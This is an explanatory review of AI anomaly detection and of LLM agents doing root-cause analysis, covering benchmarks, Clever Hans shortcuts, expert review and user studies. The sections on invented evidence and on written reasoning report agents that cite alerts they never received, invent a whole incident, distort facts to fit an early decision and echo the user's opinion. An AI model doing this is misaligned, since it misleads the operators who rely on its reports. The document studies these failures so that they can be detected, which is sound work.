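An agent can test one hypothesis against another. For the VAV unit, it might consider whether the valve is faulty or the supply water is cool. It could then check the other units on the same hot-water pipe. If their valves also opened at 11:40, cool water is the likelier cause, because several valves are unlikely to fail in the same minute. If only one valve opened, the likelier cause is a fault in that valve or its controller. The agent's report would describe the equipment, so it may be correct without showing why the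 detector flagged the unit.

Most tests of such agents use cloud services, where researchers can cause faults deliberately and record what follows. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) contains 335 failures from three business software systems, with 68 GB of measurements, logs and traces (records of requests passing between programs). Depending on the question, the agent must identify the faulty component, the reason for the failure, the time it began, or a combination of these.

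Three newer benchmarks change the task:

- Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, recorded how each of 500 faults spread through the system, so that they could check the agent's causal story as well as its answer.
- Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, saved 754 failures in two services, an online shop and a train-ticket system. Agents choose their own queries, but every agent that asks the same question gets the same reply.
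- Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) has 59 incidents. An agent scores zero if it misses any root cause, and otherwise its score is the share of its listed causes that are correct. Naming the one true cause and one innocent component earns 50%.

| Benchmark | Cases | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | 335 | 11% in January 2025 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet); about 39% in 2026 (RCAFlow with DeepSeek-V3) |
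| OpenRCA 2.0 | 500 | 21% in June 2026 (average of 11 models, exact set of causes) |
| Cloud-OpsBench | 754 | 86% on the shop and 67% on the ticket system in 2026 (GLM-5.1 with the Codex agent software) |
| ITBench-AA | 59 | 47% in May 2026 (Claude Opus 4.7); 56% in late 2026 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

The last figure comes from the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. The RCAFlow figure combines results for the three OpenRCA systems cited in Gopal and Krishnan's *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026). A separate score tracker, LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%. Stronger models than most of these were available by December 2026, so the scores may understate what the newest models can do.

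The scores also depend on the system under test. In Cloud-OpsBench's main comparison of 11 models, GLM-5.1 led on the online shop with 78% but scored 53% on the ticket system, where GPT-5 led with 68%. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) warn engineers in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* not to treat a benchmark's overall winner as a recommendation for their own system.

### What background knowledge adds

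RCAFlow's 39% depends heavily on written troubleshooting knowledge. Without its knowledge base, it solved only about 12% of the OpenRCA cases.

Gopal and Krishnan tested the value of such knowledge more directly. They extracted the abnormal measurements in advance, gave GPT-5.2 the same ones each time, and varied the instructions. Without diagnostic rules, GPT-5.2 solved 11 of 78 failures. They then had GPT-5.2 study failures from a sister system, along with the correct answers, and write rules for telling the faults apart. With these rules, it solved 28 of the 78.

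As a control, the model also wrote rules using only the names of the faults and measurements, and it solved 15 cases with them. These rules looked reasonable, but 53 of the 180 measurements they cited as signs of a fault never registered as abnormal in the data, compared with 1 of the 168 cited by the rules based on past cases. This is a reason to be cautious about asking a model to write a plant's fault table from general knowledge, although the difference between 28 and 15 solved cases fell just short of statistical significance.

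The original instructions told the model to prefer the component that became abnormal first, much as Sipple and Youssef advise technicians to look at the earliest abnormal readings. Deleting this instruction raised the number of solved cases from 11 to 19 in a single run. Gopal and Krishnan suspect that the half-hour windows often began with traces of the previous fault, so the earliest abnormality belonged to a different incident. Looking at the earliest abnormality may still suit a VAV unit whose readings were normal before the alarm.

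### Tests on industrial equipment

There is less evidence for machines. In *AssetOpsBench*, Patel and Zhou (2025) tested agents on condition monitoring and maintenance planning with more than 140 questions written by people. The benchmark has since grown to 467 scenarios. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that the strongest model on the leaderboard, gpt-4.1, completed about 65% of tasks. That model dates from 2025, so current models can probably do better. The tasks cover operational questions in general, so the score doesn't measure how often a model diagnoses a fault correctly.

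Muhammad and colleagues ran tests that are closer to explaining an alarm. Their language-model method did better on heating and cooling faults than the existing methods they tested, but a technician who followed it would still look in the wrong place first almost three times out of four.

Raw sensor data is also hard for language models to interpret. In *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025), the small model GPT-4.1-nano generally detected anomalies better from summary statistics than from raw readings. It also tended to raise false alarms. *S2S-FDD* (2026) converts sensor readings into sentences about trends, cycles and deviations, so that a language model can diagnose faults without having seen examples of them.

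Success on cloud failures may not carry over to machines, because software often records an explicit error message. In Wang and colleagues' hardest cases on the ticket system, the programs looked healthy but ran slowly, without such clues. GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy cases, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, of which the best model solved 29%. A worn bearing or a drifting thermometer seldom produces an error message either, so the hard cases are probably the better guide to industrial equipment. They also leave out physical checks that a technician can make and a software agent cannot, such as measuring the air with another thermometer.

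### Right answers with poor support

Grading only the final answer can make an agent look more reliable than it is. In OpenRCA 2.0, the models named at least one correct faulty service in 76.0% of cases on average, but traced a verified path from it to the observed symptom in only 61.5%. So in roughly one in five of the cases where a model named a correct service, it gave no verified account of how the fault spread.

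Wang and colleagues checked whether agents had collected the evidence needed to confirm their diagnoses. GPT-5 gave the right answer in 68% of cases on both the online shop and the ticket system, but it gave nearly half of those answers without complete evidence (33.1% of all cases on the shop and 29.4% on the ticket system). In another 18% of the shop cases, it named the right component but got the type of fault wrong or left it out.

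In one of their examples, a currency service had stopped working because it was set to send requests only to programs with a "production" label, and the programs behind it lacked that label. An agent could see that the service had nowhere to send requests, read the setting, and correctly diagnose a mismatch, but its evidence would be incomplete if it hadn't checked the labels.

To check whether their grading was too strict, Wang and colleagues examined 100 investigations that were correct but not fully supported by evidence. In 73, the agent had stopped at a telling error message without tracing its source. In 22, the evidence it had gathered also fitted other faults. Only five had confirmed the cause by a valid route that the grading had not credited.

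The software around the model can increase how often it provides complete evidence. When Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in Codex, a program designed for coding agents, instead of a simple loop of queries and replies, the share of ticket-system cases with complete evidence rose from 38% to 81%. Accuracy rose less, from 55% to 67%. The model processed about 60% more text per case, so each report would cost a company more.

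### Misread and invented evidence

In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) examined 1,675 OpenRCA runs by five models. The agent misinterpreted the data in 71.2% of runs. In 39.9%, it mistook a symptom for the root cause, the same error as replacing the VAV unit's heating valve. Most of the runs failed, since the best model solved only 12.5% of cases.

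Kim and colleagues blame the shared agent design more than the models, because all five models had similar problems. They may be partly right, but the model matters too. When Gopal and Krishnan ran the OpenRCA agent with the newer GPT-5.2, it solved about 22% of the same 335 cases.

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) counted invented evidence separately from misread data. They defined invented evidence as an alert, measurement, log or trace that the agent cites but never received. They ran six open-weight models on 48,000 simulated failure scenarios and had GPT-5 label the reasoning in 3,073 of the results. Invented evidence belonged to the most common group of reasoning failures, along with weak evidence, unsupported causal claims and events in the wrong order. Four other failures were the clearest warning signs of a wrong answer: fixing on one hypothesis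 too early, going in circles, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief that later evidence contradicted. A correct diagnosis was at least 45% less likely when any one of these four occurred.

An agent may also invent an entire incident, as happened in *Causely* (2026), a vendor's test of its own product, when the system had no active fault. The vendor responded by giving the agent an explicit "no active root cause" result. This case matters for anomaly detection because many alarms are false, and an agent that always finds a cause would turn a false alarm into an unnecessary repair.

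Automatic grading can miss such errors if it compares only the wording of reports. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) describes an incident in which file uploads failed because of a configuration change in a load balancer. A model correctly described the failed uploads but blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem. Its report still scored well because it shared many words with the correct one.

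### Does the written reasoning reflect what determined the answer?

A model's written reasoning can look sound even if something else determined its answer. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues warned an agent about common mistakes, such as accepting the first anomaly as the root cause. The agent acknowledged the warnings in its reasoning but still made the same kinds of mistake.

Some mismatches are easy to detect. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a checker that rejects an answer if the written derivation doesn't support it, as when the derivation leads to "invalid" for a causal claim but the final answer is "valid". The checker also looks for answers that merely repeat the user's opinion, which could matter when an operator tells the agent that the valve is probably stuck.

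A model's reasoning can agree with its answer even if the model chose the answer first. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, models sometimes distorted the facts to justify a decision they had to explain. An agent that decides early that the valve is the cause could distort its evidence in the same way. The results of *Lie to Me* suggest that using a larger model does not reliably prevent this.

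These findings only partly carry over to diagnosis, because an agent leaves a record of its queries and the replies. An engineer can use that record to check whether the agent looked at the boiler log, without relying on its written reasoning, but not whether the log influenced the answer. Researchers have to change the evidence and run the agent again to find that out.

Riddell and colleagues similarly withheld one kind of data at a time. Most models became worse at locating the fault without measurements, but they often became more accurate without traces, apparently because the traces distracted them. These results are averages over many cases, so they don't show what determined any one report. For a single VAV alarm, an engineer could remove the boiler log and rerun the agent several times. If the agent still named the water supply as the cause every time, the log was not necessary for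 its answer, even if the report had presented it as the main evidence.

### Are cited reports easier to check than blame charts?

If a report cites a drop in water temperature at 11:40, a technician can check the log, and the report is wrong if the log shows no drop. The technician can't check "valve 74%" by inspecting the valve, because the number describes the detector.

Software can do some of this checking first. *From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence* (2026), which tests agents on digital twins (software models of real systems), counts the identifiers an agent mentions that no query returned. It also compares the evidence an agent cites with the correct evidence for that case. The first check would catch an invented sensor, and only the second would catch a real sensor that is irrelevant. At a working plant, nobody has the list of correct evidence in advance, so an expert would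 have to judge relevance.

Judging whether evidence supports a proposed cause is harder than looking up a log entry. Gopal and Krishnan asked two site reliability engineers, who keep online services running, to judge whether the available evidence supported the known cause in a sample of 30 items. Their agreement was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The engineers had the correct answers, which an operator facing a new alarm would not have.

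A report on the currency service's failure could cite two accurate facts and reach the right diagnosis, yet omit the labels that would confirm it. An expert who checked every citation would find no error, and would notice the omission only if they knew what else to look for.

This evidence supports cited reports only indirectly, because none of these studies measured how quickly or accurately experts check a report compared with a blame chart. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) warns that fluent explanations can sustain trust in wrong outputs, so good writing alone doesn't show that reports work better. A fair comparison would give experts both formats for the same alarms, include some wrong diagnoses, and count how many the experts catch.

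## Which mistakes does expert review catch, and which does it miss?

Reviewers who know the equipment are good at catching false alarms, and a technician who visits the device can catch a wrong diagnosis. Reviewers are much less likely to notice when the detector flagged a faulty device for an irrelevant reason, and they cannot find faults that raised no alarm by reviewing alarms. Finding those errors requires testing the detector or inspecting devices it did not flag.

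### A daily review at Google

Sipple describes a pilot at Google in which detectors monitored more than 15,000 devices in 145 office buildings in California. The devices included VAV units, boilers, shade controllers and electricity meters. A facilities team reviewed the anomalies daily and decided which needed a repair ticket. Over 44% led to a call to technician support, for problems such as stuck dampers, failing sensors, badly calibrated units and units too small for their rooms. Most of the others came from healthy devices in unusual places, such as laboratories and unoccupied zones.

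The 44% counts calls, not confirmed faults. Some technicians may have found nothing wrong, and some of the dismissed devices may have broken down later. Still, a team that finds almost half of the alarms worth a call has good reason to keep checking them. Sipple and Youssef warn that false alarms can take so much time to check that a detector becomes useless.

Microsoft faced a similar problem when it connected its building-management software to its maintenance system. Each building reported about 2,000 heating, ventilation and air-conditioning faults a day. At two minutes per fault, one building would have kept eight people busy full time, so the company needed a way to select the faults that mattered before anyone looked at them.

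Google later adapted its method to monitor computer systems at other companies. In *Event Monitoring with explanations on the Google Cloud*, Chatterjee and Sipple (2022) say that the original was designed for tens of thousands of devices in hundreds of buildings, but they give no newer figure for the share of alarms that lead to a call. They list five tasks for a technician after an alarm: decide whether it is real, diagnose the problem, set its priority, apply a fix, and check that the fix worked. None of these requires the technician to ask why the detector flagged the device, or whether other devices are faulty too.

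### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example in a VAV unit | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A healthy unit keeps a laboratory unusually cold | A reviewer who knows the room |
| Right alarm, wrong component | The valve gets the blame for cool supply water | A technician's visit and a record of the repair |
| Right alarm, wrong reason | The damper is stuck, but the detector reacted to the hour | A test of the detector |
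| Missed fault | A sensor drifts, but the score stays below the threshold | An inspection of unflagged devices |

False alarms are the easiest to catch because the reviewer often knows something that the detector doesn't, such as what a room is for.

When an explanation points to the wrong component, such as a valve that is working, the daily review usually misses the mistake because calling a technician is still the right decision. The technician may find the mistake on site. If the team records which part needed repair, as technicians did for the 53 VAV failures, it can count how often the explanations pointed to the wrong part.

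The expected values shown beside an attribution can also mislead. In the unit that lost its hot water, the expected valve position was 50% at 11:54, but Chatterjee and Sipple give it as 6% at 12:24. Airflow had risen, which presumably made a different normal reading the nearest one and so changed the baseline. A technician who treated the expected value as the correct setting would have got two very different answers half an hour apart.

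A technician can repair a real fault without noticing that the detector raised the alarm for a different reason, as with the detector that reacted to the hour while the damper happened to be stuck. This could happen with Sipple's building data, which include the hour as an input. Checking the score after the repair might expose the error, because the score should fall if the stuck damper caused the alarm. But the technician would have to check at the same hour, since otherwise the score might fall only because the hour had changed.

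### Estimating the number of missed faults

Suppose 300 of 15,000 devices are faulty, and the detector flags 200 devices, of which 88 are faulty. Reviewers who judge every alarm correctly will calculate a precision of 44%. They will see none of the other 212 faulty devices, so they cannot know that the detector finds only 29% of the faults.

The list of alarms would look the same if the buildings had only 100 faulty devices and the detector had flagged 88 of them. The detector would be finding 88% of the faults, but the reviewers would still calculate a precision of 44%. However carefully they reviewed the 200 alarms, they could not tell which situation they were in.

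A random check of unflagged devices could show roughly how many faults the detector missed. In the original example, 212 of the 14,800 unflagged devices are faulty, or 1.4%, so a sample of 500 would contain about seven faults. Scaling up from seven gives an estimate of 207 missed faults, which is close to the actual 212. But with a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80 to 430 missed faults, which means the detector could be finding anywhere from 17% to 52% of all faults.

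Inspecting 500 devices to find seven faults is expensive. The team could find more faults by starting with devices just below the alarm threshold, which are more likely to be faulty if the detector ranks devices well. But that sample would not be representative, and it would miss any faulty device that scores far below the threshold.

Another option is to create faults deliberately, as researchers did when they disconnected disks in Scality's storage system. This measures what share of those faults the detector catches, but not how well it detects kinds of fault that nobody thought to create.

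### Right for the wrong reason

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around him. Researchers use his name for models that give correct answers based on irrelevant information.

Models trained on industrial data can learn to rely on irrelevant inputs. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the problem, describes a model that predicted the quality of sheet-metal products from sensor data. The model relied on production speed, which was irrelevant, instead of the force applied to the metal. According to the survey, models tend to rely on irrelevant inputs when the relevant ones are noisier. A model given precise speed readings and noisy force readings could therefore rely on speed.

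Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, measured how often anomaly detectors do this. They used MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, in which people had outlined the defects. They trained three detectors and traced each anomaly score back through the detector's calculations to individual pixels, producing a map of the areas that had raised the score. They then calculated

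Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

Detection accuracy is the AUC on a scale of 0 to 100. Explanation accuracy measures how well the map matches the outlined defect, from 0 for no overlap to 100 for a perfect match. A detector with high detection accuracy but low explanation accuracy recognises defective products mostly from areas outside the defect.

The table shows the product with the highest Clever Hans score for each detector. Kernel density estimation scores an image by its distance from the training images. The deep one-class detector uses a neural network to convert the image into features and measures how far those features are from normal.

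| Detector | Product | Detection accuracy | Explanation accuracy | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| Autoencoder | Bottles | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Deep one-class | Toothbrushes | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |

Someone who tested the toothbrush detector only on its verdicts would have concluded that it worked very well.

The Clever Hans score is a rough measure. If a map puts equal weight on one quarter of the outlined defect and none elsewhere, its explanation accuracy is 50, so a perfect detector with that map would have a Clever Hans score of 50 even though it relied only on the defect. The score also counts the explanation method's mistakes against the detector. The individual maps are more convincing. For bottles photographed from above, the autoencoder's map highlighted fine details near the edge instead of a large contamination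 in the centre.

### Why each detector makes its own mistakes

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these errors come mainly from the structure of the detectors, so more training data would not remove them.

Kernel density estimation has trouble with large numbers of inputs, because the distances from an image to all the training images become similar. The score is then approximately

score ≈ (distance from the average normal image)² + constant

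An image of wood can differ from the average because of a hole or because of its grain. Suppose the grain adds 0.01 to the squared distance at each of 10,000 pixels, while a small hole adds 1 at each of 50 pixels. The grain then adds 100 to the score and the hole only 50. The detector may still flag the board, but two thirds of the score comes from the harmless grain. Sensor data could cause the same problem, since a long time window can also have thousands of inputs.

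An autoencoder's score depends on which parts of the input it rebuilds poorly, and those may not be the defective parts. It could rebuild the contamination in the bottle more accurately than some of the normal details around it. In a machine, it might similarly rebuild a stuck sensor's flat signal very well and make larger errors on healthy signals that fluctuate.

The deep one-class detector depends on its features. A network trained to recognise objects learns to ignore many differences between images, which may include defects. On images of open zippers, the detector relied more on the edge of the fabric than on the opening.

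Because the three detectors make different mistakes, Kauffmann and colleagues combined them by putting their scores on a common scale and averaging them. A very high score from one detector could then trigger an alarm even if the other two gave low scores. The combination had a lower average Clever Hans score than the deep detector, and its maps overlapped with the defects more often than the individual detectors' maps did.

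The combination was also less accurate at detecting defects than the deep detector alone, as expected, since the other two detectors had average AUCs of only about 63, compared with 88 for the deep one. The Clever Hans score is detection accuracy minus explanation accuracy, so part of its improvement came from worse detection. Kauffmann and colleagues rank the combination first on both measures together, but a factory that cares mainly about catching today's defects might reasonably prefer the deep detector alone.

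### When conditions change

The 2020 study warned that such detectors might fail under new conditions but did not test this. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) tested it with D2Neighbors, a simple detector that scores an image by its squared distance from similar training images. The tests used the five products where D2Neighbors worked best. The detector's maps mostly highlighted the real defects, but part of the score came from the background. The researchers separated coarse patterns from fine ones and found that this part came mostly from fine, pixel-level detail.

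They then changed the software that shrinks the photographs before the detector sees them. The new software smoothed the images, which improved their quality but removed much of the fine detail. Every anomaly score fell, and the share of defective products that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

Once the researchers knew the reason, the repair was simple. They blurred every image first, so that the detector could no longer use the fine detail. They did the same for PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares small patches of an image with patches from normal images. The table shows the average F1 scores.

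| Detector | Original images | New resizing software | New software, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

People who reviewed only the alarms would probably not have noticed the failure. All the scores fell, so healthy products would have set off fewer alarms too, and the reviewers would have seen a shorter list with no obvious increase in mistakes. Resetting the threshold might have recovered some of the missed defects, but only if someone had realised it was necessary. A plant could have the same problem after replacing its sensors with ones that filter out noise, although the study tested only images.

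The researchers also give an example of how an average can hide a problem. They built a COVID-19 X-ray classifier on top of a general model of medical images, and it was 88.6% accurate overall. It made no mistakes on images from one source, but it wrongly identified 40% of healthy patients from another as having the disease.

The general model treated X-rays as similar because they contained similar printed text. A building team could run a comparable check by calculating the share of dismissed alarms for each building, room type and device type.

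### Auditing a detector with a small decision tree

Audits also work on data other than images. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduces Trustee, a program that trains a decision tree to imitate a model and keeps only the branches that handle the most data. An expert checks those branches for rules that make no sense. The researchers then change the data to test whether the model depends on the suspicious inputs.

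They examined seven published models for network traffic and found at least possible signs of a flaw in every one. They chose models whose results they could reproduce, and they warn that the seven do not represent the whole field.

One of the seven was Kitsune, an anomaly detector built from autoencoders that uses 115 measurements of network traffic. The test data contained an attack by Mirai, malware that takes over connected devices and uses them to flood a target with traffic. A small decision tree using only two measures of traffic volume closely reproduced Kitsune's scores. The recorded attack traffic had about six times as many packets per second as normal traffic. When the researchers spread the attack's packets out over time, Kitsune's scores fell into the normal range.

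Traffic volume is a sensible sign of a flood, but it was too narrow a basis for detection, and Kitsune could have missed a slower attack. Reviewing the alarms from the original attack would not have shown this, because all of them would have looked correct.

A more extreme case was a classifier for Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server reveal data from its memory. The classifier identified every example in the original test data. The researchers then created 1,000 attacks that, unlike the originals, closed the connection after stealing the data, and the classifier missed all of them.

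A small tree can also mislead the auditor. Another model identified whether traffic had passed through a VPN, a type of encrypted connection. A tree that checked just three bytes of data reproduced all the model's decisions on the test cases. Those bytes mainly reflected a difference in how the two kinds of traffic had been recorded, so an expert who read the tree would have been right to distrust the model. But removing the three bytes would not have fixed it. When the researchers altered them, the model's F1 score stayed at 0.955, because the model could use many other irrelevant clues. The score fell to 0.398 only when they altered the first 128 bytes.

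Jacobs and colleagues say that their audit can prove a model has a problem by finding one such flaw, but cannot prove that a model is sound if it finds none. The audit needs an expert who knows both the data and the task, and they have not automated the expert's part.

The expert who audits a detector may not be the one who repairs the device. Sipple and Youssef distinguish between experts who use explanations to improve a system and those who use them to improve the model. If an attribution points to the hour of the day, a technician may ignore it and inspect the damper. Someone responsible for the model should change the hour, score the reading again and see whether the alarm disappears.

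### Returning verdicts to the detector

A team can use its verdicts to change the alarm threshold, exclude certain devices, or label data for retraining.

Reviewers' verdicts on alarms can support raising the threshold, for example if they dismiss nearly every alarm that scores just above it. The verdicts can't show whether lowering the threshold would be better, because nobody has judged the devices that score below it. Adding a few of those devices to the daily list would provide that evidence.

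Excluding rooms from monitoring can make a detector look better while it catches fewer faults. In the example with 200 alarms, suppose that laboratories and unoccupied rooms account for 90 of the 112 false alarms and 6 of the 88 real faults. If the team stops monitoring those rooms, 104 alarms remain, of which 82 are real. Precision rises from 44% to 79%, but the detector now finds six fewer faults and will miss every future fault in those rooms.

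A separate detector for laboratories would be safer. Google's software already groups similar devices into cohorts and compares each device with the others in its cohort. In a cohort of laboratory units, a cold room might be normal, while a stuck damper could still stand out. This requires enough laboratories to train a detector, and someone has to tell the software which rooms are laboratories.

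Labels can teach a detector what real faults look like, but some detectors can use them more easily than others. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, point out that autoencoders have no natural way to learn from known anomalies, while their own detector, FCDD, has one. FCDD turns an image into a map of anomalous areas and adds up the map to get the anomaly score. They report that training it with about five defects outlined by people significantly improved its performance.

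On a standard set of small photographs, the earlier detector Deep SVDD, which learns only from normal images, had a reported AUC of 0.65. Deep SAD, a version that can also learn from labelled anomalies, reached 0.95. However, its labelled anomalies were a large collection of unrelated photographs, which are much easier to obtain than a technician's verdicts. Neither result shows how much 50 verdicts on dampers and valves would improve a building's detector.

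A detector given only the label "faulty" can also learn the wrong reason. If every confirmed fault came from one building, the detector might learn to recognise the building. Liznerski and colleagues found that one-class detectors can rely on watermarks in images. An outline of the defect provides more guidance because it marks the part of the image that matters.

For sensor data, the equivalent is a list of the readings relevant to the fault. Sipple and Youssef's technicians could provide such lists, but they found it impractical to say how much each reading mattered. On a review form, technicians should therefore probably tick the relevant readings instead of assigning percentages. The team could compare these lists with the attributions, and investigate the detector if many correct alarms were attributed to readings that no technician ticked.

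### How a detector learns to ignore a fault

A wrong verdict can do more damage than a wasted visit if it becomes training data. FCDD's training formula shows how. If *s* is the average value of the map for an image, the penalty during training is

- *s* if the label is "normal"
- −log(1 − e⁻ˢ) if the label is "anomalous"

Training adjusts the detector to reduce the total penalty. A real fault with *s* = 3 and the correct label has a penalty of 0.05, so it barely changes the detector. If a reviewer labels the fault as normal, the penalty becomes 3, and training lowers the score.

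Now suppose that the same fault produces identical readings each time, and that reviewers confirm it *b* times and dismiss it *a* times. Setting the slope of the total penalty to zero gives the best value of *s*:

s = log(1 + b/a)

*s* is 1.79 with five confirmations and one dismissal, but only 0.18 with one confirmation and five dismissals, which may be too low to raise an alarm. A real detector would not follow the formula exactly because it also has to fit many other readings, but repeated dismissals would still lower its score.

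Readings that nobody reviewed can have the same effect if the software labels them normal. If a fault lasts a day and the technician's verdict applies to only one of the device's 288 readings from that day, the other 287 count as dismissals. The verdict should therefore cover the whole period of the fault.

Sipple's detectors could learn to ignore a fault even without an expert's verdict. They retrain regularly on recent data to account for seasonal changes, and the method labels every recorded reading as normal, including those from faulty devices. This works when faults are rare and short. A fault that lasts for weeks may produce enough readings that the detector treats them as another normal mode.

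For example, suppose 200 devices each send seven readings every five minutes, and the detector retrains on the last 30 days of data. One device has been faulty throughout that time and has contributed 8,640 of the 1.7 million observations. Sipple's method trains a classifier to distinguish real observations from random points. His benchmark tests used at least 30 random points for each real one, which here would be about 52 million. If each of the faulty device's readings stays within one fifth of its range, only about 660 random points will fall in the same region. Real observations would then make up 93% of the points there, so the classifier could learn to score the fault as normal.

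The device would disappear from the daily list even though nobody had repaired it, and reviewers might assume it was working properly. To prevent this, the team could remove devices with open repair tickets from the training data. It could also keep recordings of past faults and score them again after each retraining. If a stuck damper that scored well above the threshold last month now scores below it, the team should keep using the old detector until it finds out why.

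## Do explanations help experts notice that the model is wrong?

A fault can go unnoticed because the detector doesn't flag it or because the person reviewing the alarm dismisses it. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015) point out in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* that a system's misses include both. If a detector flags 80% of faults and the analyst recognises 75% of those, the system catches 60%. Explanations are supposed to help the analyst, and in experiments they often do when the model is right. When the model is wrong, they sometimes help people notice and sometimes make them more likely to accept the mistake.

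### Measuring an analyst's effort

Siddiqui and colleagues judge an explanation by how many features (inputs) of the flagged reading an analyst must see before recognising the anomaly. Software reveals the features one at a time, in the order the explanation gives. They call the number needed the minimum feature prefix, and a lower number is better.

The order of the readings matters a lot when the problem is a mismatch between them. Suppose the two-sensor heating unit also has a humidity sensor, unrelated to the other two, and reports a valve position of 2, a temperature of 0 and a humidity of 1.5. If the software ranks each reading by how unusual it is on its own, the valve comes first, humidity second and temperature last. An analyst who can recognise the fault only from the mismatch between valve and temperature would need to see all three readings.

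The sequential method of Siddiqui and colleagues takes the earlier features into account. At each step it adds the feature *j* that minimises

f(features already shown, xⱼ)

where *f* is the probability density that the detector has learned. With the valve at 2, the temperature should be about 1.6, and a reading of 0 is 2.7 standard deviations below that. The temperature therefore comes second, and the analyst needs only two features.

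Testing this on people would have been slow, so Siddiqui and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled anomalies to stand in for the analyst. Their measure, the minimum feature prefix, counts only real anomalies. Showing the most suspicious evidence first could also hurry an analyst into accepting a false alarm, and the measure would not record that mistake. The researchers acknowledge that their explanations may not help analysts clear normal readings. They add that if the detector flagged a real anomaly for an irrelevant reason, the features that matter may come late in the list.

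### What operators ask for

Fung and colleagues surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems, five of them in security roles. Each saw a sample explanation of an attack on the SWaT water-treatment testbed, given as a list of components, and rated how useful such a list would be from 1 to 5. The researchers varied the length of the list and the chance that it left out the manipulated component. The table shows the average ratings, with the chance of omission in brackets.

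| Components listed | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

A list of all 34 components, which cannot leave out the right one, scored only 2.43.

Fung and colleagues conclude that operators would like to see 10 to 20 components. But the longer lists in the survey also had lower error rates, which makes them look better. At the same error rate, the shorter list scored at least as well in four of the five possible comparisons. At 10%, for example, five components scored 4.14 and 20 components scored 3.14. The exception is the 5% rate, where the difference between 4.29 and 4.43 equals one extra point from one person.

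The low error rates were also hypothetical. The best combination of methods the researchers tested came closer to the medium column, where a list of ten scored 2.86. Two respondents said that operators and their organisations would be unlikely to trust a model with a high error rate.

In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Brian Ashcraft, an engineer at the chemical company Dow, says that operators abandon AI advisers that can't explain their conclusions. In his view, operators are obliged to switch off something they can't explain because they are responsible for keeping the plant safe.

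Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, in *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, asked operators about a prototype built for them. It used an autoencoder to find anomalies in a 900-megawatt unit of the coal-fired power plant that LEAG runs at Boxberg in Germany. A dashboard explained each anomaly in five ways:

- similar anomalies from the past, whose causes the staff might already know
- a chart of how much each signal contributed to the reconstruction error
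- the actual trend of a signal beside the trend the autoencoder expected
- alarms that the control system had raised at the same time
- a short summary in plain language.

In September 2023, the team interviewed five operators for about 15 minutes each during a training day. They ranged from trainees with a few months' experience to people who had worked at the plant since it was built. All five rated the chart of contributions highest, because it would help them decide where to send a colleague to check. They also liked the comparison of trends, which they now make in several manual steps. The team added the plain-language summary after the interviews at the operators' suggestion, so nobody rated it. The operators agreed that AI should alert them but never intervene by itself.

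The interviews show that the operators liked the dashboard, and Dix and colleagues say the results confirm the value of these techniques. But the dashboard ran on exported data, and nobody measured whether it helped the operators find faults or reject false alarms. The most popular chart ranks signals by reconstruction error, which often puts the wrong component first, and the operators could not have discovered that in a 15-minute interview.

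### Factory workers and radiologists

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model. The maps sometimes improved people's performance, but they often had no effect or made it worse. Müller also found that people can like an explanation without working better with it.

In one of the most encouraging experiments, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland to inspect photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. Some workers, chosen at random, saw only the score, while the rest also saw a heatmap of where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. The researchers repeated the experiment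 with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

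Heatmaps improved balanced accuracy in both experiments without slowing participants down. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for faulty and faultless items.

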